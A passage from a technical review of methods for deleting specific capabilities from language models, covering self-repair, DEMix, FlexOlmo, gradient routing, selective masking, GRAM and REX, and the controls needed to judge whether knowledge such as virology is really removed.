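Li and Subramani use two checks for circuits that can also distinguish specific from general damage when parameters are deleted. Suppose deleting a block lowers a model's chemistry score from 70 to 40, while random deletions of the same size lower it only to 65. Most of the loss is then due to the choice of block. But if the history score also falls from 70 to 42, the damage isn't specific to chemistry.

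### Selective damage without a module

Even a highly selective loss doesn't show that the deleted parameters stored the lost ability. Neuropsychologists faced this problem when they inferred separate brain modules from double dissociations, such as one patient's trouble with abstract words and another's with concrete ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced this pattern by damaging an artificial network that pronounced written words.

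The network had layers for spelling, meaning and sound, but no part reserved for abstract or concrete words. Damage to the connections leaving the spelling layer mainly affected abstract words. Damage to a "clean-up" circuit, which turned a rough pattern of meaning into the nearest familiar one, mainly affected concrete words. Concrete words depended more on this circuit because their richer meanings gave it more information to use. Random damage to either set of connections could also produce either deficit.

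Some modellers dispute whether fully distributed networks can produce genuine double dissociations, and Plaut's network did have separate layers. But every word used these layers, so they did not correspond to the two deficits. *Commentary on Thomas* mentions a similar dispute over whether regular and irregular past tenses come from separate mechanisms for words and rules or from a single integrated system. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general rule for discovering modules. He adds that lesions still constrain theories, because even one dissociation can count against a whole class of models that can't reproduce it.

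Deleting an expert could mislead a developer in the same way. Suppose the expert helps a model read chemical formulas, while other parameters hold the facts about the compounds. Deleting it would ruin the model's score on a chemistry test written in formulas and leave its history score intact, and random deletions might do neither. But the model could still answer the same chemistry questions if they named the compounds in words. Selective damage therefore shows that the expert supplied something the test needed. Whether the model has lost the knowledge depends on whether it can still answer when asked in other ways.

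### Self-repair

A network may already have a second way to perform a task before the deletion, as in the networks that learned addition twice. Language models can also compensate for a missing part within a single forward pass, without any training. In this effect, called self-repair, removing the part changes the inputs to later layers, and their outputs change in ways that make up for some of the loss.

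In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much later layers compensate when an earlier layer's output is changed. They tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared a direct effect with a total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit, or raw score, of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

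For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage should spread to later layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some late feedforward networks normally lower the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer stopped raising that score. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost score.

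McGrath and colleagues use a small example to separate a back-up from a correction. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and ablation sets x to 0. A back-up can have f = 0 when x is intact and f = u when x is missing, so y equals u either way. A correction that erases x has f = −x, so y is 0 either way. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but only the back-up preserves a useful output, because the correction was already cancelling x before the ablation.

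Self-repair also occurs for single attention heads, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found in several families of models running on ordinary training text. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

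Possibly 30% of the repair came from the normalization step just before the model reads off its predictions. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the vector enough to make S/S′ equal 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, rather than −0.5, so more than half of the loss seems to have been repaired. But rescaling multiplies the scores of all tokens, so it only strengthens preferences that the rest of the model already had and doesn't provide a second route to the answer.

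Layers can also partly cancel each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to a token's vector. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The correction was larger when the previous layer added more, so removing that layer's addition should also remove some of the correction. The total effect could therefore be small even if the model has no back-up.

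These experiments temporarily replaced single layers or heads and measured the score of one token at a time, so they don't imply that a model would keep 70% of a capability after someone deleted the experts for it. A drop in score measured after a deletion already includes the effect of any self-repair, so self-repair can't cancel that result. But it does make the result harder to generalize, because a model may compensate on some inputs and not on others. A test on which the model fails to compensate would then give a false impression of what the whole model can do.

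### When the score stays the same

The reverse mistake is to conclude from an unchanged score that the model didn't use the block. McGrath and colleagues warn against this, and suggest that a model may be more likely to keep its performance when a more important component is ablated. If two blocks can do the same job, like the duplicated unit in the sum-and-difference example, removing either one alone would leave the score unchanged, so neither would seem to matter. A developer who wanted a smaller model might then remove both and lose the ability. A developer searching for the source of a dangerous skill might rule out both, although the skill depends on at least one of them.

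The early layers of OLMoE may be a case of this kind, since Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of the eight active experts there with little effect on the next token. Removing blocks in groups is the natural check, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to test them all. A layer with 64 experts has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three.

An unchanged score can also come from a weak test. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the test could easily miss a loss of three or four points. And a block may matter only for inputs the test doesn't include.

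### What the shared layers keep

Training on chemistry text may also improve the shared parameters, for example in how attention processes formulas, and deleting the chemistry block doesn't undo this.

A simple model shows how much of a capability can remain after deleting the parameters specific to it. The model has one shared weight, s, and a separate weight, e<sub>d</sub>, for each domain d. It has fully mastered a domain when s + e<sub>d</sub> = 1. All weights start at 0, and training reduces the sum of the squared errors (1 − s − e<sub>d</sub>)<sup>2</sup> across domains.

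Suppose only chemistry needs the skill. The shared weight and the chemistry weight then receive identical updates, and both end at 0.5. Deleting the chemistry weight leaves half of the skill in place. A model never trained on chemistry would have none of the skill, so the remaining half comes entirely from the chemistry data.

Now suppose eight domains all need the same skill. The shared weight receives eight updates for every one that a domain's own weight receives, so it ends at 8/9 and each domain's weight ends at 1/9. Deleting the chemistry weight leaves 8/9, or 0.889, of the skill. But a model trained on only the other seven domains would reach 7/8, or 0.875, so only 0.014 of that 0.889 comes from the chemistry data.

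In both examples, someone who tested only the model with the deletion would find a substantial ability. They could tell where it came from only by comparing that model with one that never trained on chemistry. Real networks don't divide skills so neatly, so researchers have to measure the size of the residue experimentally.

### DEMix: deletion compared with never training

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison using an early modular language model trained on eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. The model has eight experts in place of each feedforward network, one per source, and each training document used only its own source's expert. All documents shared the attention layers and the embeddings.

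To test removal, the researchers switched off one domain's expert and let the model handle that domain's text with a weighted mixture of the other seven. They also trained a new model from scratch with the domain replaced by out-of-copyright books. They measured perplexity, where lower is better and a value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The last column below is calculated from their results as

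share left = (never trained − expert off) ÷ (never trained − all experts).

The score is 0% if deletion leaves the model no better than one that never trained on the domain, and 100% if deletion does not reduce its performance.

| Domain | All experts | Domain's expert off | Never trained on domain | Share of improvement left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 29% |
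| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 31% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 13% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 35% |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | −42% |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | −28% |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 21% |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 18% |
| Average perplexity | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 17% |

Deletion removed most of the improvement that came from a domain's own data. In six domains, between 13% and 35% of it remained. In the other two, the model did worse after deletion than a model that had never trained on the domain. Gururangan and colleagues infer that most domain-specific learning happens in the experts. Shared layers could in principle keep much of the gain, but they don't seem to have done so here.

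However, the comparison may understate the residue. The retrained model had eight working experts, including one for books, while the model with the deletion had seven. The retrained model's shared layers had also never adjusted to an expert that was later removed. Both differences probably helped the retrained model, and they may explain the negative values.

A model can also know something about a subject without having trained on a particular source that covers it. The model that never trained on the news articles still saw newswire sentences and web pages, which probably contributed to its fairly low perplexity of 25.0. Experts for other domains can help as well. When Gururangan and colleagues added eight experts for new kinds of text, perplexity on medical papers fell by 2.4% on average, even though the medical expert was unchanged.

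Gururangan and colleagues ran the removal test only on their smallest model, which has about half a billion parameters in total. They measured how well it predicted text from the deleted domain, but didn't ask it questions about law or medicine. They state that they can't guarantee the model has fully forgotten a domain, because the attention and embeddings are shared. They also didn't measure how quickly a new expert could restore the old performance, though their method for adding experts would have suited such a test.

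### FlexOlmo: deleting everything the data changed

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid the residue in the shared layers by not training those layers on the removable data. Their model is a mixture of experts for organizations that want to contribute data without handing it over. It works as follows:

1. The developers train an ordinary dense model, with 7 billion parameters, on public text.
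2. Each data owner copies its feedforward networks to make a new expert, then trains this expert and its row of the router on private data. The attention layers and the public expert stay frozen.
3. The developers combine the public expert and the owners' experts in one model.
4. To withdraw an owner's data, they delete that owner's expert and its row of the router.

The deletion leaves the model that the developers would have built without that owner, so the design itself provides the comparison with a never-trained model. There is a small exception if the developers take the optional step of tuning the router on public documents similar to the private ones. All the experts are present during that tuning, so the router's remaining rows could retain a slight trace of a deleted expert.

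Ai2 (2025), the institute behind FlexOlmo, tells contributors that they can deactivate their data at any time. The design supports this claim well, but the claim is about data, not capabilities. In the full test, the developers combined the public model with seven experts, each trained on a set of text that stood in for private data. The public model had not trained on any of these sets. The table below compares three versions of the model on tests related to four of them.

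| Test | Public model | Expert for that subject alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing news | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed the news expert, the model's score for writing news fell, while its scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. According to The Decoder's *FlexOlmo enables organizations to collaboratively train LLMs without data sharing*, the comparison also covered multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics.

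News is a weak test of whether deleting parameters removes a capability. The public model, which hadn't trained on the news set, scored 76.0, only 4.7 points below the full model. In the test, a model continues an article from its first 32 tokens and another language model grades the result for quality, coherence and fluency, so much of the score reflects general writing ability. An owner who withdraws news articles can be confident that no expert trained on them remains, but the results don't show that the model has lost the ability to write news.

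Deleting the mathematics expert would probably remove much more, because the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics. But the other seven experts may have learned some mathematics too. The one trained on educational text scored 13.6 by itself, and the seven might score higher together than any does alone. The never-trained comparison for that deletion is the model with those seven experts, and its mathematics score could well be above 8.2.

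Memorized text also shows why the comparison matters. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues gave a model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checked whether any of ten continuations closely matched the original. The full model reproduced 0.7% of the documents, and a dense model trained on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6%. The public model had never seen the data but still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation. A successful deletion should therefore lower the rate to about 0.1%, and a rate above zero would not by itself prove that traces of the data remain.

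Keeping the shared layers frozen allows clean deletion but may lower performance. In a smaller experiment with four sets of text and 24 tests, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model that trained all its parameters on the same data scored 51.5, but used about twice as much computation. With equal computation and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Some of the 3.7-point difference between the first two scores may come from improvements to the shared layers that freezing prevents.

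### Controls for a removal claim

The two experiments included different controls:

| Control | DEMix | FlexOlmo, news expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of equal size | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unrelated tests | Not reported | Yes |
| Varied test formats | Not reported | Not reported |
| Never-trained baseline | Yes, with books as a substitute | Built into the design |
| Relearning cost | Not reported | Not reported |

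The random deletions used for comparison should match the real one in size, type and layer. If the real deletion removes whole experts, the random ones should too, because deleting the same number of weights scattered across the model could do a different kind of harm. One random deletion isn't enough, since some blocks matter more than others. With 19 random deletions, the chosen block has a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage by luck alone.

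Tests of other capabilities should cover subjects closely related to the deleted one as well as distant subjects. If deleting chemistry spares poetry but ruins biology, the developer has removed more than intended. All the tests should also be about equally difficult for the intact model, so that general damage isn't mistaken for the loss of one capability.

Testing the model in varied formats checks whether another route to the capability survives the deletion. For chemistry, one could use multiple-choice questions, written answers and multi-step problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and ask some of them in another language. The best score is the one to report, because the claim is that the model fails in every format. The best of many noisy scores will look high even for a model with no knowledge of the subject, so the same tests should be run on the never-trained model.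 A wide range of formats makes the claim much stronger, though no finite set can prove that no other route exists.

A baseline model never trained on the subject should otherwise have the same design and training as the original. Deciding what data to leave out is difficult because a subject such as chemistry also appears in news reports, cookery books and court cases. If training a second large model costs too much, a developer could compare smaller models instead, though larger ones may behave differently.

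Relearning cost measures the head start. One trains both the model with the deletion and the never-trained model on the same material, and records how much each needs to reach a chosen score:

relative cost = training needed after deletion ÷ training needed by the never-trained model.

If the first model needs 2 million tokens to reach 60% and the second needs 20 million, the ratio is 0.1, and premise 4 fails. A ratio near 1 suggests that the deletion left little of use. Both models should have the same number of parameters available for learning, so the experimenter may have to replace the deleted block with an untrained one. Each model should also have training settings that suit it, because poor settings could make relearning look harder than it is. Any measured token count is an upper limit, because someone might later find a method that needs fewer tokens.

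Researchers can check whether knowledge survived the deletion by retraining the model on half of the facts and testing it on the other half. If retraining restores answers about the held-out half, and the never-trained model shows no such gain, the remaining parameters still contained the knowledge.

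## Models trained so that a capability can be deleted

DEMix let every document change the shared layers, while FlexOlmo let private data change none of them. Other methods control more finely which examples may update which parameters. With these methods, the developer labels text that teaches a target capability, sets aside a block of parameters for that capability, limits how much the text can change other parameters, and deletes the block after training.

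The earlier example with one shared weight and one weight per domain shows why this could work. In that example, deleting the chemistry weight left half of a skill that only chemistry needed. If chemistry examples can't change the shared weight, the chemistry weight rises to 1 and deleting it removes the whole skill. When eight domains need the same skill, the other seven raise the shared weight to 7/8, and the chemistry weight supplies the remaining 1/8. Deleting the chemistry weight then leaves 7/8 of the skill, the same as in a model never trained on chemistry.

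In real models, general abilities may come to depend on the removable block unless the model is also trained without it. Nobody can label all the text relevant to the capability, so some of that text will update the wrong parameters.

### Gradient routing

Training works backwards through a network, finding the gradient of the error at each value computed along the way, and uses these gradients to update the weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, added a multiplier to each backward step. If G(v) is the gradient at v, and v feeds into later values u, then

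G(v) = Σ<sub>u</sub> α<sub>vu</sub> G(u) ∂u/∂v.

When every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks its path, and each example can have its own α's. The α's don't change the model's forward calculation.

In their main test of deletion, the researchers added neurons to some layers of a model with 28 million parameters and trained it on children's stories. Training on selected words in stories about forests or trees updated mainly the added neurons. The researchers then deleted these neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the general damage this caused.

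When some of the forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the target ability than data filtering, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. Filtering leaves unlabelled forest stories in the training data, so the model learns from them in full. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust when the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. After accounting for gradient routing's damage to general performance, they found that it did no better in this test than RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a finished model's activations on target text. The damage grew with the share of the data they routed.

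Cloud and colleagues call the advantage with missing labels "absorption". Once labelled examples have built useful features in the block, similar unlabelled examples use those features too, which reduces the training pressure to learn them elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the token vectors. After training, that position was also linked to "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

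A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, shows why general performance needs checking. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on biology papers from the target set but by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage wasn't selective. After repair training on general text and a brief test of relearning, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers but only 0.03 above on general text. The increase on the biology papers was still 0.17 with the 20 routed words left out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

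### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. Blocking a gradient at an activation also alters the updates to everything before it, and it still lets target text change the weights that lead out of the block. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients normally and then discards the updates to parameters outside the block. It treats three kinds of text differently:

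- Text labelled as the target updates only the removable block.
- Text labelled with confidence as general passes through the model with the block switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work alone.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the block reserved for Spanish. To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model, they compared it with ordinary models trained on varying amounts of Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the remaining model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

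The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The block contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer. Shilov and colleagues compared the result with two models trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

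They converted each model's loss into the amount of computation that ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. A value of −95% means that the model predicts a subject only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the computation.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking, block deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −95% | −96% | −99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | −7% | −67% | −38% |
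| General subjects | +10% | +15% | −5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because they used the saved computation to train on more general text. Selective masking lost about 5% on these subjects (the paper also gives 6%) and much more on subjects close to biology. It removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, probably because articles in other categories also contain some biology, which the filtered models learned without restriction.

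The model with the deleted block took about as long to relearn biology as the filtered models did. It needed 350 training steps to return to the ordinary model's loss on biology, compared with 325 for the weak filter, 350 for the strict one and 50 for RMU. On the measure of relative cost defined earlier, selective masking scored between 1.0 and 1.1 and RMU about 0.15. Because a generally weaker model might learn more slowly, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the point where they matched the selectively masked model on general subjects. Selective masking still needed about as many steps as the weak filter, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

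This version of the method is less useful to a developer who also wants a model with the capability. The model was already poor at biology before the deletion (−85%), because biology articles could update only a small part of it. Looser masking and a larger block improved this to −30%, but the loss of biology after deletion was then only 88%, smaller than with either filter.

### GRAM: one module for each restricted subject

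Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted a single training run to produce several models with different abilities. Cloud worked on this study too, so all three methods come from overlapping teams. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), keeps a large core feedforward network in each layer and adds a small one for every restricted subject. The layer's output is

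h<sub>out</sub> = E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + Σ m<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>),

where E<sub>1</sub> is the core network and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it isn't. Unlike a mixture-of-experts layer, it has no learned router, because the developer chooses the modules.

Text on virology always updates the virology module, but it updates the core, attention and embeddings only with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. General text always updates the core, and in 20% of batches the model also runs with a randomly chosen module, so that the core works whether or not a module is present.

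Letting restricted text update the core is a compromise, because deletion then leaves some of the skill behind. In the example where only chemistry needs the skill, updating the core with probability 0.5 would give the shared weight half as many updates as the chemistry weight, so a third of the skill would remain after deletion. Judging whether GRAM leaves much behind in practice requires comparing it with models that never trained on the text.

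Roland and colleagues report most results as compute ratios. A ratio of 0.95 means that the model's loss matches that of an ordinary model after 95% of its training. They first divided children's stories into 48 topics and gave four topics their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.94 on the core topics, while filtered models scored 0.96 on both. With the "deadline or time limit" module off, GRAM scored 0.61 on that topic. A filtered model that had never seen the topic still scored 0.65, because most of what a model needs to predict one kind of children's story also appears in the others.

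The next experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM performed about the same as filtered models on general text and on the four subjects, whether a subject's module was on or off. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five. In a limited relearning test, GRAM and the filtered models had similar results, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect.

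Controlling updates may not be necessary when the labels are complete. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on general text only, froze it, and added a small set of trainable weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. This simpler method matched GRAM in the main comparison. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when only half of the text had labels. In the half-labeled test, its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

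GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary ones as size increased. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion parameters GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the researchers attribute to its settings. They judged all these models by their text prediction and didn't test whether later instruction training would weaken the separation. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible where a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

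### REX: adding removable experts to a finished model

Gradient routing, selective masking and GRAM all act while a model first learns a subject. A developer with a finished model needs a way to move knowledge that is already spread across its parameters. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose one for mixture-of-experts models, called REX (relocating into removable experts). It has five steps:

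1. **Add experts.** For each original expert, the developers subtract how often the router chooses it for general text from how often the router chooses it for target text. They copy the eight experts with the largest differences in each layer, then shrink the originals' outputs to between 30% and 70% of their former size.
2. **Train with masks.** Target text updates only the added experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The router learns from both. On general text, the developers set the added experts' routing scores to minus infinity, so the model has to manage without them. Attention, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen.
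3. **Separate the routing.** Two further penalties push target text towards the added experts and general text away from them.
4. **Excise.** The developers delete the added experts and their rows of the router.
5. **Clean up.** They apply RMU to the remaining model. It pushes activations on target text towards a fixed random direction and keeps those on general text close to their previous values. It changes expert networks in only three layers.

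The first routing penalty acts on the average share of routing weight that the added experts receive. On Intern-S2, for example, it applies when this share is below 75% on target text or above 2% on general text. The second acts on their rank. If h is the highest routing score of any added expert and s<sub>K</sub> is the lowest score among the original experts that would be chosen, the penalty on general text is

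max(0, 0.1 − (s<sub>K</sub> − h)).

If s<sub>K</sub> is 1.20 and h is 1.15, the gap and the penalty are both 0.05. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the penalty is zero.

The added experts' share of the routing weight rose to 65–76% on biology text and 35–47% on cybersecurity text. The separation was incomplete, since the added experts in the biology version of Intern-S2 still received 20.2% of the weight on general text.

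### How much excision removes

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They measured the target knowledge with the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The fifth column below, calculated from their results, is the drop in score due to excision as a fraction of the points above 25% just before excision.

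| Model and test | Original (%) | After relocation (%) | After excision (%) | Above-chance score removed by excision | After excision and cleanup (%) | Cleanup alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 33% | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 28% | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 12% | 33.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 44% | 28.2 | 31.8 |
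| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39% | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 6% | 29.4 | 30.9 |

Excision lowered Intern-S2's biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. This loss of 15.1 points is about 28% of the model's original 54.4-point margin above chance, so much of the tested knowledge stayed in the retained parameters. The cleanup then lowered the score by another 34.7 points, more than twice as much as the excision. In Gemma 4, excision alone had very little effect.

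In their abstract, Jin and colleagues report a much larger effect of excision, 48.4 points for Qwen3.5 on biology, but they measured it after the cleanup. The cleaned model scored 80.8% with the added experts put back and 32.4% without them. They conclude that the experts store the target knowledge. But before the cleanup, the model scored 62.9% without these experts, so they were not the only place where it had the knowledge. The cleanup changed only three layers, and the added experts may raise the score partly by giving target text a route around those changes. The comparison doesn't distinguish this effect from knowledge stored in the experts.

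Another experiment suggests that the extra masks and penalties did not move more knowledge into the removable experts. When training used only the rule about which text updates which experts, removing the experts lowered Intern-S2's biology score by 15.8 points, from 84.2% to 68.4%. With the full method, removing them lowered the score by 15.1 points, from 79.4% to 64.3%. The full method's final score was lower mainly because the method had already reduced the score before the experts were removed.

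### The random-excision control

REX is the only one of these four methods whose main results include random deletions. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted eight original experts from each layer of the relocated Intern-S2 model for biology and kept the added ones. Over five attempts, the WMDP biology score averaged 78.9% and never fell below 77.9%, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the added experts instead. MMLU scores were about the same either way, at 82.4% and 82.3%.

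The choice of experts clearly mattered, since the gap was far larger than the variation between random deletions. But the random experts matched the added ones only in number. The added experts received most of the routing weight on biology text, while a random expert out of 256 receives very little. Deleting the original experts that the model uses most for biology would be a stricter comparison. The control also covers only one of the six combinations of model and subject, and it covers the excision but not the cleanup.

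### Losses in nearby subjects

Jin and colleagues divided MMLU into subjects close to the target and all others. The close subjects were ten in biology and health for the biology models and four in computer science for the cybersecurity models. The scores after REX include the cleanup.

| Model and target | Nearby subjects, original (%) | Nearby subjects, REX (%) | Other subjects, original (%) | Other subjects, REX (%) |
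|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 81.8 | 58.5 | 82.5 | 81.4 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 87.4 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 69.7 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |

The models lost between 15 and 23 points in the nearby subjects but less than 3 in the others. The overall MMLU average hides most of this loss because subjects near biology make up only 15% of the questions, and those near cybersecurity only 3%. A hospital or a software company would notice the difference even if the overall score barely changed.

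These losses come mainly from relocation and excision. When Jin and colleagues applied only the cleanup to Intern-S2, it kept 85.8% in biology and health, and its WMDP biology score was just 3.7 points higher than with the full method. They argue that the cleanup alone suppresses answers to the target test but leaves the related knowledge in place.

The damage also extended to at least one distant skill. After REX removed cybersecurity from Gemma 4, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though further training brought it back up to 69.9%.

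### After ordinary further training

Developers normally train a model further after a removal, and this can restore the removed knowledge even when the new training data is unrelated to it. Jin and colleagues trained every model on the same 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, leaving out the dataset's life-science parts. They compared REX with nine unlearning methods, excluding any that had badly damaged general abilities.

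For REX itself, they put the added experts back before this training and removed them again afterwards. They also trained a version with the experts left out. The table shows WMDP scores in per cent before and after training, separated by an arrow.

| Model and test | Original, after | REX, experts put back | REX, experts left out, after | RMU | Lowest unlearning method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
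| Qwen3.5, biology | 84.0 | 32.4 → 42.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 → 78.3 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 64.6 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 55.7 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3 | 28.2 → 27.3 | 35.9 | 27.5 → 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 35.9 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1 | 29.4 → 34.0 | 35.7 | 26.8 → 35.7 | 35.5 |

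REX finished with the lowest score in all six cases, by 19.5 to 33.2 points on biology and 1.5 to 13.3 on cybersecurity. This is the strongest result in its favour. On biology, models that received only the cleanup rose to 78.8%, 81.0% and 71.5%, so relocation and excision made the removal considerably more durable.

The scores with the experts left out matter more for a model whose weights are public. Anyone who trains such a model further won't have the deleted experts, so they can't put them back to collect the new updates and then delete them again. With the experts left out, the biology scores were between 55.7% and 64.6%. These were still below the scores of every unlearning method, but on Gemma 4's cybersecurity test the score was level with the best of them.

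Without the life-science material, the Qwen3.5 version with the experts left out rose from 32.4% to 63.0% on biology, nearly the same as the 62.9% it scored after excision and before cleanup. The simplest explanation for the earlier low score is that the cleanup hid knowledge that excision had not removed.

All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, which are a narrow measure of a capability because a model can pick the right option without being able to explain or use the answer. The REX results also come from a very recent preprint by REX's developers, who ran each training stage with a single random seed.

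### The four methods and the controls

Together, the studies cover all four kinds of evidence, but no single method has all of them:

| Control | Gradient routing | Selective masking | GRAM | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of equal size | Not in the main results | Not reported | Not in the main results | One of six cases |
| Unrelated tasks | Loss on other text | Loss on other subjects | Loss on other text | Several benchmarks |
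| Never-trained baseline | Small model only | Two filtered models | Filtered models | Not reported |
| Relearning cost | Fixed small sample | Steps to recover | Fixed small sample | Ordinary further training only |

The selective masking study has the best evidence that deletion didn't make the capability easier to relearn than it would be for a model that never had it, because it measured how much training each model needed. GRAM used a fixed sample, which shows how far a model recovers with limited material but not how much it would need to recover fully. Neither study deleted random blocks for comparison, but this is a less serious gap than in REX because both showed that general performance survived and that the remaining model resembled one never trained on the subject.

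Chance accuracy is a poor substitute for the score of a model never trained on the target papers when evaluating REX. Such a model might use general biology knowledge to score well above the 25% expected by chance on WMDP biology, so part of the 64.3% that Intern-S2 retained after excision may not come from those papers. One could check this by training two small mixture-of-experts models, one with the target text and one without it, then applying REX to the first and comparing it with the second before any cleanup.
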